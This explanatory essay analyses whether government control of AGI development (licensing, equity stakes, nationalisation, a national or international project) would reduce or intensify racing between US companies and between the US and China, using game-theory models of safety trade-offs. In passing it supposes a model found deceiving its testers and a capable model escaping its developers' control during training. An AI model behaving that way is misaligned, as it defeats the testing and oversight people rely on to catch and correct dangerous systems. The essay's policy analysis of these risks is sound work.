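# Would government control of AGI projects reduce or worsen the race between developers and between states?

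## What government control of AI development could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading developers are private companies, mostly in the United States and China, and they compete hard with one another. Politicians, researchers and some of the companies' executives have proposed that a government take more control by regulating the work, buying stakes in the companies or running the projects itself. Observers disagree about whether that would ease the competition or make it more dangerous.

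Government control could affect two competitions. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals compete for customers, investors and staff, while the United States and China compete for military and economic power. A measure that eases the competition between companies can worsen the one between states. If the US government merged the leading American developers into a single programme, they would stop racing each other, but Chinese leaders might decide that they had to hurry. A safety test that delayed every American model by three months would leave the American companies in the same order, but would reduce their lead over China by up to three months unless Chinese developers also waited.

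### The terms of the debate

In this debate, a race is a contest in which fear that a rival will finish first leads a party to move faster, or less carefully, than it otherwise would. President Trump gave an example in November 2026, when an interviewer from the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked why the dangers of AI did not spook him: "So we're racing China, and that makes it worth the risk." According to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), he went on to say that the risk is less real than people claim, so the race may be only part of his reasoning. The lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, in time or capability. Trump estimated that China was one year behind.

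Carelessness matters because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that scientists have little consensus on how hard this will be for systems smarter than people, and that losing control of such a system would be irreversible. Fear of coming second often rests on the idea that AGI would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every rival. Nobody knows whether it would, but a government that believes so has a strong reason to hurry even if the belief is wrong.

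Superintelligence normally means AI far more capable than any human. But in September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. An American official who uses the phrase may therefore be referring to AI no more capable than current chatbots.

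The main developers in the United States are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China's include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which are also companies, though The Wire China reported that a state-backed fund was finalising talks to invest in DeepSeek.

### Seven forms of control

Government control means any arrangement that gives a state power over what frontier developers train or release. Frontier developers are the organisations that train the most capable models of their time. One such arrangement is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company. Commentators use the term "nationalisation" loosely. For example, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) applies it to talk of a 5% government stake.

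The table lists the forms of control roughly in order of strength, with the likely effect of each on the number of competitors, their motives and their speed. The entries are judgements based on how each form works, and the order is debatable. For instance, a 50% voting stake gives a state more power than many contracts it could impose by law.

| Form | Number of competitors | Motives | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
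| Reporting and testing duties | Same | Nearly the same | Slower by the length of the test |
| Licensing with power to block | Same, or fewer if small firms cannot meet the terms | Cutting corners pays less | Slower releases; training may continue |
| State contracts | Same, unless one firm wins all the work | Shift towards whatever the state pays for | Often faster |
| Equity stakes | Same | Companies' motives change only if the state has votes; the state gains from growth | Same or faster |
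| Legal compulsion | Can fall | Orders partly replace profit | Either way |
| Single national project | One at home; as many states as before | National instead of commercial | Either way |
| International project | Fewer states, if the main rivals join | Shared among members | Whatever members agree |

### Reporting, testing and licensing

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of any training run that used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). They also had to explain how they would limit the run's hazards and disclose the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order did not require companies to run any particular test or report any particular capability. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's own order, signed around the start of June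 2026, asks companies to voluntarily submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. That September, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Blindsides CEO Buddies With Plan for Wild Power Grab*, White House factions weakened the testing order while fighting over how much to regulate.

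Duties like these don't remove any competitors or change their reasons to hurry. Officials do learn more about upcoming models, though, and an official who learns that a model is dangerous may then want the power to stop it.

Licensing gives a government the power to block or shut down AI systems. Before the November 2026 elections, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, with an appeal to the federal courts. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran filed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Homeland Security secretary order companies to throttle, suspend or shut down AI products. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause.

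David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, objects to the whole move toward government control. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he expects a federal department of AI whose reviewers will demand changes before each release. He thinks they will use that power to suppress opinions they dislike, eventually creating "a surveillance and censorship state". His objection would stand even if licensing slowed the race, because it concerns how a government would use a veto over releases. It also bears on the race, because a regulator busy policing speech would have less time for safety.

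Sacks was speaking just after Democrats won both houses of Congress. A month later, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of AI legislation was still unclear. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers pretty hard at current levels of concern.

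A power that covers only release also leaves a gap, because a company that cannot sell a model can still use it internally and start training the next one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, before release, a thief could take the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or a capable enough model could escape its developers' control during training. Blocking release reduces what a company earns by being first to market, but it does much less to deter a company or government that wants the capability for itself.

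### Contracts and orders against single companies

Governments are also large customers. If a government pays for security, developers have a reason to be careful, but if it pays for capability ahead of China, they have another reason to hurry. A government can also refuse to buy from a developer. The Pentagon, for example, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to the department's systems.

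On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Axios (2026) observed that Washington normally reserves such treatment for foreign adversaries.

The US government already has considerable power over a developer in which it has no stake. But an order against one company mostly helps its rivals, which have no new reason to slow down and may gain some of its customers.

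### Public stakes and ownership

Public ownership of AI companies was under discussion by June 2026, when Trump told reporters that a government share would be almost "a partnership with the American public". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly been suggesting since early in Trump's second term that OpenAI donate a stake in itself to a government fund and that other companies follow. A July *Financial Times* report put the proposed stake at 5% of each leading company, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). CNBC, quoted by Techdirt, estimated that 5% of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

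On 28 September, interviewers from *TIME* asked Trump whether he would nationalise the frontier laboratories, and he said no. When they asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

In 2025 the US government invested $8.9 billion in Intel for about 9.9% of its common stock and received no board representation, according to CoinGape. A shareholder in that position cannot order a company to delay a training run. If the government held stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic on the same terms, both companies would still have the same rivals and reasons to compete.

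Owning shares in AI companies would also change the government's own incentives. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion. The stake would be worth $60 billion, so the government would have a financial incentive to help the company grow. An official who wanted to hold back a model would also be proposing a loss to the public fund. It is hard to say how much this would matter, since Trump wanted speed before the government owned shares in any of these companies. "We're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning," he says in a transcript published by TIME (2026). The financial motive might matter more under a later president who was inclined to slow down but found that doing so would hurt the budget.

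If the government buys its shares, the companies receive cash they can spend on computing power. Fortune (2026) described a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year as a bailout. Donated shares, as in Altman's plan, bring in no money. The Miami Herald reported that it was unclear how the government would acquire the equity. Trump's officials were also divided over where the proceeds should go, though this has no bearing on who decides what the companies train. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund.

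Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a say in AI companies' decisions as well as a share of their ownership. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Any company with $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half its stock, in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to a summary obtained by Associated Press (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). The public would also get equal representation on each company's board (PYMNTS, *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*).

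This could affect racing between American companies in a way that the Intel model could not. With half the votes at every large developer, the commission could hold all of them back at once, so none would fall behind another by waiting. It would also have little reason to care which company came first, since it would own the same share of each. But the dividend could make the commission reluctant to slow development. Sanders proposes to pay out 5% a year from a fund that he values at $7 trillion, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. Those payments depend on the companies staying valuable, and voters might not forgive a commission that reduced their dividends. The bill also would not change China's reasons to race. According to TAG24, it has virtually no chance of passing.

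Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for full nationalisation, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and saying that oligarchs should not hold it. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every major technological revolution eventually attracts calls for central management or ownership. Even full nationalisation would not by itself reduce the number of competitors. A state could own five laboratories and let them keep competing, and the number would fall only if the state merged them or closed some.

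### Legal compulsion and single projects

The American government might be able to merge AGI developers in practice without owning them. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence. It also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities in the market. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that officials could use these powers to direct developers to work for a government project and to reserve for it the computing resources needed for frontier training. A company outside the project would keep its owners but lack the computing resources to train a frontier model. She adds that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but that its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

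Orders that transfer chips from private firms to a government AGI project could sharply reduce the number of American competitors. They would not necessarily slow development, because the project could use those chips.

A national project, often called a "Manhattan Project for AI", is a single AGI programme that one government runs or directs. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a project would end the race between companies in the United States while making the race with China its official purpose.

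Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, proposes that a government project have risk thresholds at which work must halt, a board of technical experts with legal authority to refuse new training runs, and a standing option to give up the goal of building AGI quickly. However, she expects that such a project would probably aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries. Her safeguards would then have to restrain an organisation pursuing that aim, led by people who had taken their jobs in order to win the race.

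An international project, which several states would own or govern together, is the only form in the table that could reduce the number of states in the race. Whether it does depends on who joins. A project of the United States and its allies would leave out China, which might see it as much the same as a better-funded American national project.

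## How a race lowers safety: the formal models

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, to explain how developers who all want to avoid a disaster could still cause one by racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that many later papers cite. The model is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand how a national project would affect safety.

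### Racing to the precipice

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by being less careful. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

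In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it by each trimming safety a little, seeing the others do the same, and trimming again.

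The result depends on what the teams know. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is small, cutting corners matters more than capability. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the paper's formulas for better-informed teams, when µ is 1, which means that a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

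| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

These chances of disaster illustrate the model and are not forecasts. More enmity raises the risk in every row, and so do more teams. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a crowded race is unlikely to be weak.

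"Racing to the Precipice" finds that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that can see a rival just behind it will cut precautions to stay in front. A government that tests every company's models and publishes the results could therefore make the race more dangerous. But the teams in this model choose their safety level only once, and the finding can reverse when developers can watch and respond to one another.

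### A leader and a follower

The version with two teams that know each other's capability is the closest to a contest between the United States and China. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win, the follower must set its own safety just below s − D, and its AI then works with a probability of about s − D. Undercutting therefore pays if

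s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it settles at D/e, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, safety settles at 0.5, an even chance of disaster. If the American government pools the companies' researchers and chips and the lead grows to 0.3, safety rises to 0.75. But if Chinese officials find a government project twice as threatening as a company, enmity rises to 0.8 and safety falls to 0.375, lower than before the project. The project makes safety better only if enmity stays below 0.6, since 0.3 divided by 0.6 is the original 0.5.

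With two competitors, centralising makes the race safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity does. If the lead already exceeds the enmity, safety is at its maximum and a longer lead adds nothing. The formula uses the follower's enmity because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. While America leads, the result depends on how much Chinese officials fear an American victory, not on how Americans feel about a Chinese one.

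The rule changes if the leader also has close rivals at home. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works when enmities differ, in which case the leader's safety cannot exceed D/e for any of its rivals. If a second American company is only 0.05 behind, with an enmity of 0.25, it limits the leader's safety to 0.2, even though competition with China alone would allow 0.5. Merging the two companies would raise safety to 0.5 without any gain in capability. Even the project that alarmed China, with its safety of 0.375, would be safer than the unmerged leader. So if American companies are racing mainly against each other, merging them could improve safety even if it made rivals abroad considerably more hostile.

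In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same industry resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Consolidation can help in some environments, as can the entry of a cautious public developer.

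Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why companies go too fast. A company that speeds up improves its chances of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' stakes. In the paper's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

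Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the model so that racing companies would choose that speed, so neither figure is a finding. The common rule also binds everyone in the race, while a government can bind only the companies it has authority over.

### Which game the states are in

In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the race leaves the leader with 0.5 and the follower with 0.3, whereas they would get 1 and 0.6 if both took every precaution. But the follower could then win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.6 to almost 0.8. An agreement to be careful would fail unless something stopped the follower from doing this.

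Supporters of racing tend to see the choice between states as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out that view as a payoff matrix and revise it in three steps into a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think the states are in a trust dilemma. The table gives one state's payoff in each outcome, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

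| Version | Both hold back | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race | Race |
| Mutual race made worse | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Racing alone worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either | Race |
| Mutual restraint worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back | Race |
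| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Hold back | Race |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because haste increases several separate risks, including misaligned AI, misuse and nuclear war. They lower the value of racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Domination might require a very large lead, and a rival could shrink that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the work. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, would limit these risks.

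The argument depends on that last step. Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't change either side's best choice, since 1 is still better than 0. After the second revision, a state that is certain its rival will hold back has no preference, and any doubt makes racing the better choice. Holding back becomes the better choice only when mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone. A supporter of racing could therefore accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers of a race and still reject the value of 5.

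Katzke and Futerman reach the same ordering by starting from the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it would give a few people enormous power at home, and a rival might start a war if it expected the system to be built. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody build it. Under these assumptions, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria.

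How much a state must trust its rival depends on the payoffs. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 1/9 (about 11%). With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, the threshold is 1/3. These thresholds are only illustrations, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to put little weight on anything but the order of their payoffs. Still, the calculation shows why Katzke and Futerman think even far-from-perfect inspections could support an agreement.

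Enmity matters here too. If a rival's victory were worth −2 instead of 0, the threshold in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version would rise from 1/3 to 3/5. A government project that frightened the other side would therefore need to come with much stronger assurances.

Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a rational government would build superintelligence despite the danger to humanity. American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control (an enmity of 1 in the model), so they go ahead. If their enmity were 0.4 and China also had a 10% chance of losing control, the expected loss from holding back would be 0.092, slightly below the 0.1 from building, and they would wait.

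Other modellers still defend the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states value relative capability over absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misalignment is a future one. In this model, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both sides cut alignment work to the minimum.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), catastrophe cancels out of the equilibrium conditions because both sides share it, leaving the fear of coming second as the reason to race. It is hard to see why it should cancel if a state's own haste makes catastrophe more likely. In Armstrong's model, the follower has to weigh that added risk before taking fewer precautions than the leader. The paper's argument fits better where officials consider coming second infinitely bad, a case it also covers.

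Part of this disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing until they stop for good, and say that the model may also apply to states. Each firm weighs the profits that further progress would add against the risk that it would end all profits. If another month would raise all future profits by 3% at a 1% risk of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 5%, it would rather stop, provided that the rival stops too. The race therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and a trust dilemma when it is high.

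The two firms can keep racing even when the risk is high. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if each firm also strongly suspects that its rival is the type that never stops.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Low risk again leads to racing and high risk to restraint, but at intermediate risk either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is the opposite of Armstrong's result about information. Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to governments,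 which can change course when they learn something new.

### What the models leave out

Armstrong's model has no regulator. Suppose that, in the original example, a regulator required a safety level of at least 0.9 from both teams. The follower could no longer lower its safety enough to win, so the leader could take every precaution and still finish first. A government can impose such a rule on two companies in its own country. But if the rule binds only the leading state, the follower sets its safety just below 0.7 and wins. The chance of disaster still falls, from 50% to about 30%, but the leading state ends up with 0.42 instead of 0.5, so it has no selfish reason to adopt the rule alone.

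Armstrong's teams also choose their level of safety only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds, in each of which a developer can follow safety procedures or skip them to move faster. A developer that skips them may lose everything it has gained, while its careful rivals lose nothing. This gives developers a private reason for caution that Armstrong's model lacks, though the assumption that only the careless developer loses fits a failed product better than a disaster that kills everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the risk grows each time the winner skips precautions, so a developer that is careless early on can still limit the danger by taking precautions later. Fudenberg and Koh also mention a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which waiting gives competitors time to learn more about a risky technology.

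The D/e formula requires both sides to know the size of the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments might both believe they are ahead, or both believe they are behind.

In Armstrong's model, a team's safety precautions always slow it down and make only its own AI safer. In practice, a developer could publish a safety technique that made its rivals' systems safer without slowing anyone down. Supporters of racing argue that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, which would make going slowly less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of systems. This disagreement matters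 because in Gan's model, if safety knowledge did not grow during a delay, going slower would only prolong the exposure to danger.

Politicians may also misjudge the danger. In Armstrong's model, it does little harm if the leader underestimates the risk, as long as it sees some, because it still takes as much care as the follower allows. It is much worse if the follower underestimates the risk. Suppose the follower in the original example thinks the danger is half its true size. It then expects to gain by undercutting the leader at any safety level where it could win, so the leader is secure only at a level of 0.2, where the follower would lose even with no precautions. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%, even though the leader has judged the danger correctly.

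A government may also care about different losses than a company does. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that count only their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted losses to society. A government has more reason than a company to count its citizens' deaths, but this will slow its AGI project only if its leaders believe the danger is real.

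## The case that a government project would reduce racing

Supporters of a government project often claim both that it would help the United States reach AGI before China and that it would make the contest less hasty. The first claim can be true without the second, since a project that doubled the speed of American development would help America win without making anyone more careful. The best argument that a project would reduce haste is that it would give the United States a secure lead and give someone the authority to use that lead to improve safety.

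### A prediction and a recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Much of it is prediction. In *IV. The Project*, he expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks the leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily and Congress will spend trillions on chips and power. He says the researchers might not become government employees, and compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, private companies that build what the military orders.

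Aschenbrenner also thinks a government project would be safer than leaving development to competing companies. He worries that competition could push companies to rush through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly produce much more capable successors. He doubts that regulators could keep up with a situation that changed every week. For example, someone might have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months based on ambiguous test results, while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the current model.

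The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, by contrast, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among the ten recommendations it considered most important in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. The commission wants Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other work. Both measures would speed up development, and the recommendation includes no condition for pausing the programme. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) adds that the Congress and administration receiving the proposal did not intend to regulate AI much. The proposal is therefore a plan to win the race, and the case that a government project would reduce racing has to rest on other arguments.

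### No American rival to beat

Suppose two American companies are a month apart and the nearest Chinese developer is a year behind. The leading company finds signs that its newest model is deceiving its testers, and it wants to pause for three months to investigate. If it stops, its American rival overtakes it after a month. A merged project could pause for the full three months and still be nine months ahead of China. The American lead over China is long enough for the pause, but neither company can use it alone. Aschenbrenner makes the same point when he says that Western companies would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead".

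Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government project could apply one set of thresholds for stopping work, so that a developer with weaker rules couldn't get ahead.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question how much a merger would reduce racing. They point out that teams inside a single project could still race each other. Team leaders might compete for chips, promotions or credit. But this racing would probably be milder than racing between companies, because members of a losing team keep their salaries and can use the winner's model, while a losing company may go bankrupt. A project director can also tell every team to stop.

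Their other objection, that a merger would remove some of the pressure on companies to be safe, is harder to answer. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Regulation could also slow the companies without merging them. Rendall and colleagues agree that it can sometimes stop a race to the bottom inside a country, though they think this is much harder between countries. A project would thus reduce domestic racing a lot if it replaced unregulated companies, but perhaps only a little if the companies were already well regulated.

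### A longer lead over China

Rival companies train separate models and repeat much of each other's work. If a government project pooled their computing power, American development would speed up and the lead over China would grow. The project could then use the extra lead to pause at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches humans and AI that far surpasses them. Hadshar and Davidson call this somewhat paradoxical, because the United States would speed up in order to slow down later.

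By a rough calculation, pooling the chips of three equally large companies might put the project just under six months ahead of where each would be alone. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make computing power about three times as effective each year, and that growth in computing power contributes about as much again, for a combined increase of roughly tenfold a year. The project would have three times as much computing power as any one of the companies, and at that rate a threefold increase takes 12 × log₁₀(3), or about 5.7, months.

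The project could also take chips away from customers. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for users. Moving all of that to research would multiply research computing by less than 1.7, a gain worth under three months, and leave none for customers. Both figures probably overstate the benefit of pooling, because the companies' chips differ and sit in different data centres, and because more chips help less if researchers are short of good ideas.

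Even so, six months could matter. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner suggests that safety might require delaying for about six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or shifting much of the computing power to alignment research. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for this, while a two-year lead would leave plenty.

If the project gained six months by pooling resources and then paused for six months, superintelligence would arrive on the same date as it would have without either. But researchers would spend the pause studying systems close to the dangerous ones instead of their weaker predecessors. This would help if alignment work needs advanced systems to study, but much less if it mostly needs time.

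Setting up the project could also use up the time it was supposed to save. A merger that disrupted research for six months would cancel the benefit of tripling the computing power. Hadshar and Davidson expect more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. Some of the best researchers might also refuse to work under Aschenbrenner's security plan, which would put them in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Sebastien Laye writes in the *Washington Examiner* (*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, 2025) that nearly all leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In a field that small, a few dozen resignations could slow the project.

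Aschenbrenner expects officials to be late and clumsy, as they were at the start of the atomic bomb project, so he proposes starting a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to give the merged organisation time to work properly. Contracts like Boeing's would also let researchers stay with their current employers. Neither measure addresses China's response, which might be to merge its own developers, perhaps faster. In the two-team model, a longer lead helps only if China's fear grows proportionally less than the lead. Hadshar and Davidson add that a government that had set up a project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead it was.

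### Keeping the lead from thieves

A lead is of little use if the follower can copy the leader's model. Aschenbrenner is most afraid that China will steal the weights of an AI that can do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own, even if it had been years behind, and both countries would have to rush. He also thinks that stealing the secrets behind new training methods would help China as much as increasing its computing power at least tenfold. At the growth rate he assumes, that is a year of progress, or about twice what three companies would gain by pooling their chips. Security may therefore contribute more to the lead than the merger.

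Competition gives companies a reason to neglect security. A company that takes strict precautions and slows by 10% may fall behind its American rivals, but if every American company slows equally, their order doesn't change. Companies also can't vet employees as intensively as a government can, or threaten leakers with prison. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner cites thought that China could probably still steal the weights even after a company's crash programme to improve security, and that getting the risk below 10% would require more or less a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that Chinese spies have almost certainly already penetrated every American frontier developer.

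A government project might start too late to secure model weights against the most capable states. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most developers are at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and reaching level 5, which is needed to stop those states, could take five years of research. At that pace, a project that started in 2027 would reach it in 2032, two years after Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence.

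A single project would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson think its weights would be harder to steal but China would try harder and sooner, and they don't know which effect would be larger. A very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The stronger reply to Aschenbrenner is that the government could protect several companies at once, or require all of them to meet the same security standard. That would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful, without merging the companies. A single project might still be better at stopping weaker thieves, such as North Korea or a terrorist group, which would be valuable but would do little to reduce the race with China.

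*Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research, as well as work on capabilities. A six-month pause inside a sealed facility might therefore produce much less alignment research than six months at today's pace.

A more basic doubt, which Jordan raises in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, is that secure weights might strengthen the incentive to race, because nobody would gain much by paying to train a model that anyone could steal. Protecting a lead can thus help the leader win without making the race less intense. But if Aschenbrenner and Gladstone are right about how weak security is, the risk of theft has not discouraged investment so far, since companies keep spending enormous sums on models they can't protect from a determined state. Better security would probably do more to lengthen the lead than to attract new racers.

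### One body that can stop the work

In a government project, one chain of command decides whether to continue. Aschenbrenner thinks elected governments, not a company's chief executive, should control superintelligence, for the same reason that they control nuclear weapons. He would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. A single chain of command matters for the race because the same people would see the test results and the intelligence about China, and could act on both.

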